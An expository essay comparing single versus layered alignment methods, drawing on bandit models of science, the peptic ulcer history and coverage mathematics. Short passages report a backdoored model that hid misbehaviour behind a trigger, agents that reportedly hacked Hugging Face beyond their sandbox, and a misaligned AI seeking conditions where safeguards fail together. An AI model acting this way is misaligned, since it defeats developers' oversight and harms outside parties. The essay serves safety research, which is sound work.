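# Complementary alignment methods and the search for a single best method

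## One alignment solution or several partial methods

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on a great deal of data instead of writing its behavior line by line, and the result is only partly what they wanted. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes misalignment as behavior out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Its examples range from side effects that a user never wanted to actions that undermine human control, and OpenAI adds that the potential consequences grow with the system's power.

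An alignment method is a technique meant to keep an AI system safe. Researchers have proposed many, and each might fail under some conditions. They could hope for a single method good enough to rely on by itself, or for a collection of flawed methods that together keep a system safe because some still work where others fail. Which hope is right affects where research money and people should go, and in particular whether a second-best method deserves any.

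### Seven example methods

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses seven methods to represent the field. Several of them add to the usual way of training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), which gives it most of its abilities. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each output and shifts towards outputs that receive higher rewards.

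In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters judge a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the main model trains with those predictions as its reward. This makes the model safer only if raters can recognize good behavior and the second network has learned their preferences accurately. RLHF costs little and makes models more useful, so many developers apply it by default. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gives some or all of the judging to another AI, which follows a written list of principles called a "constitution". AI judges can review far more outputs than people can.

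Both methods become doubtful once a model does things its judges cannot assess. Debate, weak-to-strong generalization and iterated amplification are all meant for that situation. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that a judge can referee debaters who know far more than she does. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which ideally outperforms its supervisor. Dung and Mai cite 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues in which this happened on some tasks but not on others. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs, developers train those AIs to reproduce what the person and the AIs achieved together, and the cycle repeats with the improved AIs.

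In representation engineering, researchers show a model material about a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with it, and then strengthen or suppress that pattern. Scientist AI, a proposal that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2025, would instead have developers build a different kind of system, one that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. It would attach an estimate of its own uncertainty to each answer. Bengio and his colleagues expect such a system to have less tendency to deceive people or seek power, and they suggest that it could also act as a check on systems that do pursue goals.

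It is unclear whether all seven methods could be used together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering can all be applied to a pretrained model, so combining them is mostly straightforward. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture and training method. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI could conceivably be combined with the usual approach, but that only substantial experimental work could show this.

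### The unitary model and defense in depth

Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode of a method if there is a non-negligible chance that the method fails to provide safety under that condition. A failure mode can therefore exist for years without an accident, because the condition never arises or because something else catches the problem. Some failure modes are specific to one family of methods. If people are as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths, debate is unreliable, but representation engineering is unaffected. Representation engineering could instead fail because some dangerous behavior might have no stable internal pattern for researchers to find. Other failure modes are general and can defeat methods that have little in common technically. For example, a model that learns to behave well in training and then behaves differently in unfamiliar situations could defeat both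 RLHF and debate.

Dung and Mai use the term "unitary model of AI safety" for the traditional approach, in which researchers look for a single, extremely dependable method. They contrast this with defense in depth, which means using several protections together so that some can fail without compromising safety. The standard illustration is the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which Dung and Mai take from the psychologist James Reason's 2000 work. Each protection, or layer, is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

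Nuclear power is the usual example of combining partial methods. Operators want a reactor that runs reliably, but they also monitor it for faults and prepare emergency responses. No bridge could withstand unlimited force, so bridge builders use wide safety margins and extra supports that can carry the load if one fails. Network security specialists rarely try to prove that a whole system is safe, partly because it is expensive and partly because a proof about the code doesn't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

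Dung and Mai argue that alignment should follow these fields mainly because catastrophic risks demand a high level of safety. If a failure could do extraordinary harm, even a small chance of failure is too much, and they doubt that any single method can make the chance low enough. They also cite the track record of existing methods. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues studied a model with a "backdoor", a hidden rule that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior) could not reliably remove the backdoor, even when used together. This result counts against relying on any of the three methods alone, but it is also a problem for defense in depth,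 which is supposed to prevent methods from all failing at once.

The track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who accepts the unitary model can reply that researchers have not found the right method yet. Dung and Mai credit Cappelen and colleagues (2025) with an argument that is harder to answer. Every method depends on people who write code and machines that run it, and both sometimes fail, so no method can be arbitrarily reliable. A mathematical guarantee would not change this, because the proof might rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or the provably safe system might perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

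This seems right as advice about what to deploy, but less clearly right as advice about what to research. Someone could agree that every powerful system needs many layers and still hold that the alignment layer should contain one method, as good as research can make it.

The comparison with reactors and bridges is also imperfect because a capable misaligned AI, unlike a bridge, might look for conditions in which all its safeguards fail at once. Developers can try to keep the system from learning exactly which safeguards surround it, and they can limit its abilities, which weakens it against all of them. How much safety the extra layers add depends on how often they fail together. The individual chances of failure can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent, in which case the chance of a total failure falls quickly as layers are added.

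### What developers mean by layers

OpenAI has adopted layered defense as a principle. In its statement, it writes that probably "no single intervention is the 'solution'", and it borrows the approach from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. With several defenses in place, an incident would occur only if all of them failed. Some of these defenses involve training the model to hold core safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist adversarial inputs. Others are outside the model, such as monitoring after release and information security.

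Google DeepMind's position is narrower, at least in the passage that Dung and Mai cite from its 2025 paper on technical safety. In that passage, the company appeals to defense in depth explicitly in the context of misuse, meaning people who use an AI system to do harm, which is a different problem from a system that does not do what its developers intend. Dung and Mai also cite Nanda, an interpretability researcher who argued in 2025 that his field, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is best thought of as one layer in a larger defense.

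By September 2026 OpenAI had called for structured safety documentation that goes beyond a list of layers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it asked developers to produce this documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes the argument harder to state rigorously than it is for an aircraft or a power plant.

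According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the technical part of OpenAI's guidelines has three components. The first is alignment training, in which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. The second is containment, in which developers run the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and use partly trained versions of frontier models to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. The third is live monitoring, which should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before the model does harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This doubt seems fair, because a developer can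 install every safeguard on a list and still not know whether one event would disable several of them.

A safety case can also rest mainly on one method, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an idea of what that would take. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, roughly a state in which no debater can gain much by changing strategy.
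2. In such a state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, with training still going on, the error rate does not drift past a limit ε.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The sketch also depends on human judgments rewarding correct answers reliably enough during training. The argument fails if any one of these four claims is false. With layers of protection, by contrast, one layer that holds is enough to prevent the accident. The two forms of argument are compatible, though. Under the fourth claim, the system will still make some mistakes, and a developer might well defend that claim by pointing to other protections around the system.

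*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is OpenAI's most detailed account of layering. That July, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that act on computers as well as answer questions) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now sorts its protections into four layers, including sandboxing, monitoring and the alignment of the model itself. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It relies more on alignment as the model nears release and gains wider access to the world.

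Alignment as a whole is one layer in OpenAI's scheme. Nearly all of Dung and Mai's seven methods would fall inside that layer, because the two researchers set aside monitoring, adversarial testing and governance to concentrate on training and design. A company could adopt every layer of OpenAI's scheme and still use only one alignment method. The developers' statements are therefore good evidence that the industry has given up on relying on a single safeguard, but much weaker evidence that it needs many alignment methods.

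### The gambler and the two machines

Choosing which methods to research can also be compared to a gambler's choice between two slot machines. Each machine pays out at a fixed rate that she doesn't know, and each coin she plays gives her a chance at a prize and a little information about that machine only. Suppose the left machine pays out half the time and the right one six times in ten. If her first few coins in the right machine lose, she may decide that the left one is better, play only that one and never find out that she was wrong. If she keeps trying both, she will probably find the better machine, but she will spend some coins on the worse one. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", the old nickname for a slot machine, and they call each option an arm. In bandit models of science, the arms stand for theories or methods and the gamblers are scientists,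 who may learn from one another's results through a network. The scientists benefit from transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then ends in agreement on one.

A developer can often apply several alignment methods to the same system at the same time, while the gambler in the model collects only from the machine she is playing. If the model applied directly to alignment, debate, representation engineering and the other methods would be rival machines, and once researchers knew which was best, further work on the others would be wasted.

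One reason to keep many lines of alignment research alive is that nobody yet knows which methods are any good, and a varied field is more likely to find out. This reason no longer applies once the answer is known. Another is that the methods complement each other when used together, because some succeed where others fail. This reason can still apply after the search ends. Both reasons may hold at once, but they lead to different decisions. Suppose a funder knew for certain that RLHF was the best single method. She could stop funding debate if its only purpose was to help find the best method. If it was also meant to cover for RLHF's failures, she would first have to ask whether debate still works in the conditions where RLHF does not.

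## How bandit models of science aim at one best theory

In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled people who face the same bandit problem and learn from one another's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman brought the model into philosophy of science in 2007. His 2010 paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Erkenntnis) uses a richer version and is the main source for the idea of transient diversity. Zollman's simulations support a period of exploration, but the agreement that should follow it is largely built into the model.

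### Zollman's 2010 model

In each round, each scientist in a small group picks one of two methods and applies it 1,000 times. A trial of the better method succeeds with probability 0.5, and a trial of the worse one with probability 0.499.

These methods are very hard to tell apart. The better one yields on average one extra success per round, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. If two scientists each tried one of the methods for a round, the worse method would come out ahead about 47% of the time. Each method would need roughly two million trials before the measured gap was twice its standard error.

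A scientist's belief about a method is a beta distribution, a curve that spreads her confidence over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix its shape. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, suggest thinking of α as the number of successes she has seen and β as the number of failures. Her best estimate of the method's success rate is α/(α + β). When she sees s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s.

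The simulation draws each initial α and β at random from between 0 and 4, so scientists' initial beliefs are weak. Suppose a scientist begins with α = 1 and β = 3 for some method, so she expects it to work 25% of the time. If she then sees 500 successes in 1,000 trials, her values become α = 501 and β = 503, and her estimate rises to 49.9%.

In every round, each scientist uses the method she estimates to be better, then updates her estimates on her own results and those of her neighbors in a communication network. She never tries the other method just to learn about it. Zollman thinks this is realistic because tenure, grants and prizes reward current success, and because each scientist would rather leave the testing of unpromising methods to others. The simulation stops after 10,000 rounds, and the community has succeeded if every scientist has identified the better method.

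### Why more communication can hurt

Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, scientists sit in a ring and each sees the results of two neighbors. The wheel adds a central scientist who exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees all the results. The cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also ran every possible network of up to six scientists and found that denser networks did worse on average.

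This happens because the scientists, like the gambler, learn only about the methods they use. In Zollman's example, a lone scientist expects one method to succeed 25% of the time and another 75%, but the true rates are 80% and 75%. She uses the second method, gets about the results she expected, and never finds out that she underestimated the first. If she had overestimated the first method, she would have tried it and corrected her estimate.

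Communication can spread this error to a whole field. In a complete network, all the scientists have the same data after one round, and it largely outweighs their weak first impressions, so nearly all of them prefer the same method in the next round. Suppose the better method had an unlucky start and everyone puts its success rate at 48%. They switch to the worse method, which settles near its true rate of 49.9%, and nobody produces the results that would correct the 48% estimate. In a cycle, the unlucky batch reaches only two other scientists. Scientists elsewhere keep using the better method, and their results can later lead those who switched to return to it.

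Stubbornness, like poor communication, can keep scientists from abandoning a method too early. Zollman gave groups of seven scientists stronger initial beliefs by drawing α and β from wider ranges. A scientist whose α and β are both 3,000 holds her estimate as firmly as if she had already seen 6,000 trials. When the maximum for α and β was 1,000, the cycle was still the best network. Near 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. At much higher values the order reversed, and the complete network was clearly best. Its stubborn members no longer dropped a method after one bad batch, and they had enough data to eventually give up mistaken beliefs.

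The cycle performed worse when its members were very stubborn, because many groups failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. The cycle and stubborn members each help on their own by slowing agreement, but together they make disagreement last too long. Zollman concludes that diversity is a derivative virtue, good because it keeps scientists from discarding the better method too early. Once they have had time to test both methods, diversity is no longer needed.

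However, how bad lasting disagreement looks depends on how one scores the outcome. If half the scientists still used the worse method at the end, the community's average success rate would be 49.95% instead of 50%, a loss of one success in 2,000 trials. The model counts even this small loss as a failure because its criterion for success is that everyone has found the better method. A larger gap between the methods would increase the loss, but scientists would also notice the gap more easily.

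### The benefit shrinks when problems are easy

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far the advantage of sparse networks extends. Most of its simulations used Zollman's simpler 2007 model, in which scientists know that one method succeeds half the time but don't know whether the other is slightly better or slightly worse. The simulations varied the gap between the methods' success rates, the number of trials per round and the size of the community, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. A smaller set of runs with the 2010 model gave similar results.

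With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network disappeared as the gap between the two methods widened. When the better method succeeded 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, the cycle won by less than two percentage points, and from 52.5% upwards there was no difference. This is expected, because at 52.5% about three rounds of each method give as clear a signal as 2,000 rounds did at the original gap.

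Larger communities also gained little from talking less. With 100 scientists and the original gap, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and the cycle found it 100% of the time, but the complete network needed 20 rounds on average and the cycle needed 1,977. Running more trials per round also shrank the cycle's advantage.

So a sparse network helps when the group is small, the data are few and the methods are almost equally good. Rosenstock and her co-authors point out that withholding data from colleagues seems strangest in these cases, and that there are other ways to avoid premature agreement. Scientists could keep testing methods that look unpromising, or a field could demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory.

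This is a serious objection to the advice that scientists should communicate less, but it does little to weaken the case for transient diversity. Rosenstock and colleagues note that some period of diverse beliefs is necessary for good results in all the models they discuss. If no scientist tries the better method, none can learn that it is better, even if the comparison would have been easy.

### Three assumptions in one

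A reader could come away from these models thinking that a mature field ought to have one method. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, which the models usually make together:

- *Own payoffs.* A method's chance of success doesn't depend on which other methods are in use.
- *One arm per pull.* Each trial applies a single method.
- *Agreement as success.* The community does well if all its members settle on the best method.

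The assumption of own payoffs can fail while the other two assumptions hold. Suppose one laboratory maps the structure of proteins and another searches for drugs that bind to them. Each uses a single method, but the drug search goes better once the maps exist, so a field in which everyone agreed to search for drugs would do worse than one that did both. Zollman discusses a different simplification, that a method's past successes don't change its future chances, and he grants that real theories can run out of applications or open up new ones. Relaxing that simplification would let a method's own history affect its chances, but one method's results still wouldn't improve another method's chances.

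The bandit model's limit of one arm per pull matters even if the methods have no effect on each other. Suppose Zollman's two methods are drugs that a patient can take together, and each works as often as it would alone, independently of the other. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.501, or about 75%. Giving both drugs improves a patient's chances by almost 25 percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point from learning which drug is better. Finding the better drug, which is the whole task in the bandit model, hardly matters in this example. Independence is a generous assumption, though, and real drugs or safety methods may well fail together.

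A modeler can also change the measure of success without changing the other two assumptions. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and her colleagues re-examined, the score is the average payoff over all agents and rounds. A community can then earn a good score before it agrees, but every unpromising trial lowers that score. Everyone should still end up on the best arm, because using any other gains nothing.

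It is therefore reasonable to treat agreement as success if arms can't help each other, nobody can use two at once, and everyone measures success in the same way. Under these conditions, once the best arm is known, any pull of a second-best arm is a loss. If arms can help each other or be used together, agreeing on one might lose most of the available benefit.

Adding more arms doesn't change this. Weatherall and O'Connor study problems with three or more options, and each scientist still uses one at a time. They also let scientists care about fitting in. A scientist's expected payoff from method A becomes α/(α + β) + k(a − b), where a and b are the numbers of her neighbors who used A and B in the last round, and k is how much she cares about fitting in. A method's popularity makes it more attractive to her but doesn't affect how often it succeeds, so conformity is very different from methods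 helping each other. In their simulations, conformity generally made it harder for a community to reach an accurate consensus, and in some networks it split the community into permanent camps.

### Division of labor and landscapes

Bandit models are one family of formal models of research. Researchers use an older family to study how many scientists should work on each approach. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) started this literature, and Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) describes its central question as the best distribution of effort among "rival methods" within a community.

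*Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes a passage in which Kitcher illustrates his worry. On the morning of April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory of combustion to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses these figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides shortly after noon, and no one works on the less favored theory except during that brief delay. Kitcher thinks the community would do better to divide its effort between the two theories. In his model a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, and an extra person usually adds less to a crowded project than to an empty one.

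Michael Strevens reaches a related result in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, rather than sharing it with others working towards the same goal. Strevens explains the rule as a way of dividing resources among research programs to benefit society as much as possible.

These models keep the assumption of one arm per pull, since each scientist or unit of resources goes to one program. They don't require scientists to agree on a program. A split can be best while the problem remains open, and everyone learns when a program succeeds, so the community can't lock in on a failure without noticing. The own-payoffs assumption, that a program's payoff doesn't depend on the other programs, holds only in part. Other programs don't change a program's chance of success, but they can change what that success is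 worth. If two teams are looking for the same discovery, society gains much less from the second team to find it. This makes the programs substitutes, which is nearly the reverse of complementary methods. The losing team was useful insurance before the discovery, but there is little reason to keep funding it afterward.

Landscape models represent research as a search over terrain. In the version that Michael Weisberg describes on his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, each point is a research approach, and its height is how much scientists can learn from it. They don't know the terrain in advance and have to explore it.

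Huang argues in *Landscapes and Bandits* that landscapes and bandits are two versions of one problem. A landscape may contain thousands of approaches, each of which reveals its exact value in a single visit, whereas a bandit problem has very few options, each of which needs many tries because the results are noisy. In both, agents want the single best option and tend to take whatever currently looks best, so both kinds of community can settle too early. Diversity can be very useful in a landscape. In one model that Huang discusses, groups of randomly chosen searchers beat groups of the best individual searchers on rugged terrain because they had more varied ways of moving around it. But the group is still looking for one location, so finding the second-highest hill as well doesn't help it.

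Some landscape models come closer to representing complementary methods. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) uses an NK landscape, in which an approach is a string of N design choices and the value of each choice can depend on K of the others. The parts of an approach can therefore increase each other's value, and a modeler might treat a bundle of alignment methods as one such string. But the approaches remain rivals, because each scientist adopts one at a time.

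Michelini and Osorio also drop an assumption they find in all the earlier models, that everyone judges approaches by the same standards. A climate scientist who wants global averages and one who wants regional forecasts may reasonably prefer different models. The community's score is then the average of how highly each scientist rates the approach she has adopted, so permanent disagreement is no longer a failure. In these simulations, communities did best when scientists shared everything they had tried, including approaches they thought poor, because somebody else might find them valuable. This is a good reason for lasting diversity, but it depends on scientists wanting different things. Complementarity does not, since a developer who combines two alignment methods wants the same thing from both.

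### What happened with peptic ulcers

Zollman's example is peptic ulcer disease, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In his account, researchers in the 1870s proposed two causes at almost the same time, bacteria and excess acid. Both ideas had some support for decades. Doctors observed bacteria in stomachs and occasionally reported success with antibiotics, while antacids relieved symptoms.

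Then, in 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. According to Zollman, this convincing and widely read study led researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958 and was eventually fined for it. In 1979, 25 years after Palmer's study, Robin Warren observed the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

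The story fits the model very well, because everyone in it sees the same misleading result and moves to the worse option, and almost nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. But researchers seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published his study. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examines English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, the decade before the study. Of the 162 papers analyzed, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145.

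Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and later researchers could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors came to think of ulcers as a disease of stress, especially when cases rose sharply among soldiers in the Second World War. Others could have spotted Palmer's error, since an earlier paper that he cited had warned about the choice of stain.

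The search could have missed some papers on bacteria, because it covered one database and one language, and software had assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 results. A count of papers from 1943 onwards also can't show when or why the decline began. Still, four out of 162 is a very small share for a hypothesis that was supposedly thriving until 1954. The ulcer case is therefore no longer clear evidence that too much communication ruined a good theory, and Radomski and her co-authors doubt that historians will easily find a replacement.

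Their paper also shows that the choice was never really between two arms, because by around 1950 many doctors thought ulcers had several causes acting together. One theory from 1950 attributed ulcers to a ratio, with the patient's personality, emotional strain and inherited tendencies on one side and the body's resistance on the other. People who think this way are asking how much each factor matters, which is different from asking which machine pays better.

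### One main cause, several drugs

Gastroenterologists eventually came close to agreeing on what causes the disease, which is the kind of agreement the model aims for. Doctors now accept *H. pylori* as the major cause, and few would want a permanent group of researchers arguing against it. But the standard treatment for the infection is a combination of drugs.

*Do the new ACG Helicobacter pylori treatment guidelines have implications for Canada?* lists the American College of Gastroenterology's 2024 first-choice treatments for patients who have not been treated before. Every option combines a drug that suppresses stomach acid with at least one antibiotic. One of them, bismuth quadruple therapy, consists of an acid suppressant, a bismuth compound and the antibiotics tetracycline and metronidazole. Acid suppression is therefore still part of the treatment, even though the theory that acid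 was the main cause of ulcers has been rejected.

The parts of quadruple therapy are useful for different reasons. According to *Mechanism-matched Helicobacter pylori treatment in the potassium-competitive acid blocker era*, this therapy is the recommended first choice when a doctor doesn't know which antibiotics the infection resists. It avoids two antibiotics to which resistance would be a problem. Resistance to metronidazole is often manageable if the dose is high enough, the patient completes 14 days, and bismuth adds its own effect.

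*In Vitro Susceptibility and Synergistic Effect of Bismuth Against Helicobacter pylori* (Woo, Bang et al., 2024) reports that bismuth rarely clears an infection by itself but raises the cure rate when doctors add it to other drugs. A bandit player who tried bismuth alone would correctly see that it rarely works that way and soon give up on it, so she would wrongly leave it out of the treatment.

Woo and her co-authors tested in the laboratory whether bismuth makes three antibiotics stronger against three reference strains of the bacterium, and found no interaction in any combination. They caution that drugs may behave differently in a stomach than on a plate, and three strains are not many. But if the result holds up, the assumption that each arm has its own payoff, independent of the others, could be roughly true of bismuth and these antibiotics. Doctors would still have a reason to use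 them together, which violates the assumption that only one arm is pulled at a time.

Combining drugs doesn't guarantee success. The *VTH BRAZILIAN CONSENSUS CONFERENCE ON HELICOBACTER PYLORI INFECTION* reports that triple therapy, an acid suppressant with two antibiotics, cured only 78% of patients in a Brazilian registry of first treatments. It attributes poor results with this therapy to growing bacterial resistance.

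### Are alignment methods theories or interventions?

Two theories of what mainly causes ulcers compete because at most one can be right, but interventions such as drugs compete only if a patient can't take both, or if the second isn't worth its cost and side effects. Bandit models treat both cases with the same mathematics. Weatherall and O'Connor, for example, say the arms might stand for theories or for alternative therapies. Using the same mathematics is harmless when doctors must choose one therapy, but it leaves out the possibility of prescribing two.

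Most alignment methods look like interventions, so a developer can find both RLHF and representation engineering useful and use them together. Learning that RLHF is the best single method would tell her little about which methods to combine, just as learning that an antibiotic is the best single drug would tell a doctor little about what to prescribe a particular patient.

Debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI may be hard to combine with other methods, so a company that can afford only one very large training run may have to pick one method. The bandit model assumes that each pull tries only one arm. That is nearly true in this situation, so the model is a better guide here than it is for methods that developers can simply add to an existing model.

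Alignment methods also depend on claims that are true or false. For example, debate relies on truths being easier to defend than falsehoods, and representation engineering relies on stable internal patterns. Researchers should try to reach agreement on each of these claims, and transient diversity is a sensible ideal for that work. But the claims don't compete as the acid and bacterial theories did. They could both be true, and then both methods might be worth using. Having two methods would help little, though, if both claims were false.

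The assumption that each pull tries only one arm roughly fits research time, since a researcher who spends a month on debate can't spend the same month on representation engineering. It often doesn't fit the systems that the research is meant to protect, because a developer can use several methods in one deployed model. A funder who divides a budget among alignment methods faces something like the gambler's problem, but she should judge each method by what it would add to a deployed system. The method's success rate alone might be a poor measure of that.

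The ulcer case suggests that agreement about causes and variety in treatment can support each other. Once doctors knew that a bacterium caused ulcers, they knew to include antibiotics in the treatment, and they could choose the other drugs partly by asking why antibiotics fail. Alignment researchers have no comparably settled account of why models misbehave, so they have much less guidance in choosing which methods to combine, and some of those methods may address the wrong cause.

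## How to value a set of methods

A developer who knows how often each alignment method succeeds can pick the best single method, but to pick the best set she also has to know where each one fails.

### The best method and the best pair

Suppose there are ten equally likely conditions, and the developer doesn't know which one she will face. In one of them, human raters might be easy to fool while dangerous behavior has a stable internal pattern, and in another it might be the other way around. She has three methods:

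- A succeeds in conditions 1 to 8.
- B succeeds in conditions 1 to 7.
- C succeeds in conditions 7 to 10.

Methods A, B and C have success rates of 80%, 70% and 40%, so if she can use only one, she should use A. Suppose she can use two, and the system stays safe as long as at least one of them works. A and B together keep it safe in only eight of the ten conditions, because B never works where A fails. Combining C with either A or B keeps it safe in all ten.

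The best pairs therefore all include the weakest method, and one of them leaves out the strongest. A developer who picked the two methods with the highest success rates would get the worst pair.

Each method scores 1 in a condition where it succeeds and 0 where it fails. The best single method has the highest average score, called the maximum expectation. A set scores 1 whenever any of its members does, so its score in each condition is the highest score among its members. The average of these highest scores is the expected maximum, written E[max(A, C)] for the pair A and C.

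The expected maximum of a set is at least as high as the highest expectation among its members. In every condition, the set scores at least as high as each member, so its average is at least as high as each member's average. The set's average equals its best member's average only if that member works in every condition where any other member does, as A does when B is the only other member.

The gap between them measures how complementary the methods are. It is zero for A and B, 20 percentage points for A and C, and 30 points for B and C. But the developer shouldn't try to maximize the gap. B and C protect her no better than A and C do, and no worse. Their gap is larger only because B is a worse method than A.

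Choosing by average score can go much more wrong than this. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) studies teams that are judged by their best member's result, as when a company uses only the winning entry in a contest. It proves that the k candidates with the highest averages can form a team k times worse than the best team of that size. Suppose some candidates always score slightly more than 1, while others score 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The steady candidates have slightly higher averages, but a team of three of them scores only slightly more than 1. A team of three erratic candidates averages about 2.97 if their successes are independent.

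### What each method adds

The marginal contribution of a method is the amount by which it raises the success rate of a set that already contains the others. If f(S) is the success rate of a set S, then method m contributes f(S with m) − f(S). In the example, the contributions in percentage points are:

| Method | On its own | Added to A | Added to B | Added to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | – | 10 | 60 |
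| B | 70 | 0 | – | 60 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 | – |

A and B add the same amount to C. The only condition where A works and B doesn't is condition 8, which C already covers. If the developer has C, she has no reason to pay more for A than for B, even though A is better by itself.

A method's contribution never grows as the set gets larger. This property, called submodularity, is a precise form of diminishing returns. If a set T contains every method in S, then a new method adds at most as much to T as to S. Coverage has this property because a new method helps only in conditions where all the existing methods fail, and adding methods to a set never lengthens the list of such conditions. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that the expected maximum is submodular even when scores can take many values and the members' results depend on one another.

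By this measure, B is worthless to a developer who already has A and C. That conclusion depends on each method always working in the conditions it covers. Suppose each method also has an independent 10% chance of failing altogether, perhaps because of a coding mistake. A and C together then succeed 91.8% of the time, and adding B raises this to about 97.3%, because B can take over in seven conditions if A fails. So a method can be worth having even if it covers no new conditions. The tie between the best pairs also disappears, since B and C together succeed only 90.9% of the time.

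The contributions also depend on how likely each condition is. If conditions 9 and 10 together had a probability of 1% instead of 20%, C would add only one percentage point to A. The developer might still want C if failures in those two conditions would be far more harmful than failures in the others. In that case, she should weight each condition by the harm a failure would cause as well as by its probability.

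### Choosing one method at a time

Kleinberg and Raghu show that a better test of individual methods can partly avoid these problems. They suggest scoring each candidate on potential, meaning the expected best result if that candidate could try k times independently. When candidates' results are independent, choosing the highest scorers always produces a team within a constant factor of the best one, however large the team. The factor they prove is loose, about 30, but ranking by averages can produce a team that falls short of the best by any factor.

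The test doesn't help with A, B and C, whose successes are not independent. With two tries each, A would score 96%, B 91% and C 64%, so the developer would again pick A and B. No score that rates each method separately can work for coverage in general. Suppose conditions come in blocks of eleven, and each method works in ten of the eleven conditions in one block. Every method looks equally good in isolation, but ten methods from the same block cover 11 conditions between them, while ten from different blocks cover 100. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that for any such score, there is some pool of methods from which it picks ten that share a block, even though another ten in the pool would cover about nine times as much.

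A developer could instead use the greedy procedure. She starts with the best single method, then adds whichever method contributes most to what she already has, and continues until she runs out of money. In the example she would choose A and then C, and no other pair is better.

Greedy choice doesn't always find the best set. Suppose that, out of ten conditions, one method works in 1 to 5, another in 6 to 10, and a third in 3 to 8. Greedy choice starts with the third method because it has the highest success rate. Adding either of the others then covers 80% of the conditions, but the first two methods together would have covered all of them.

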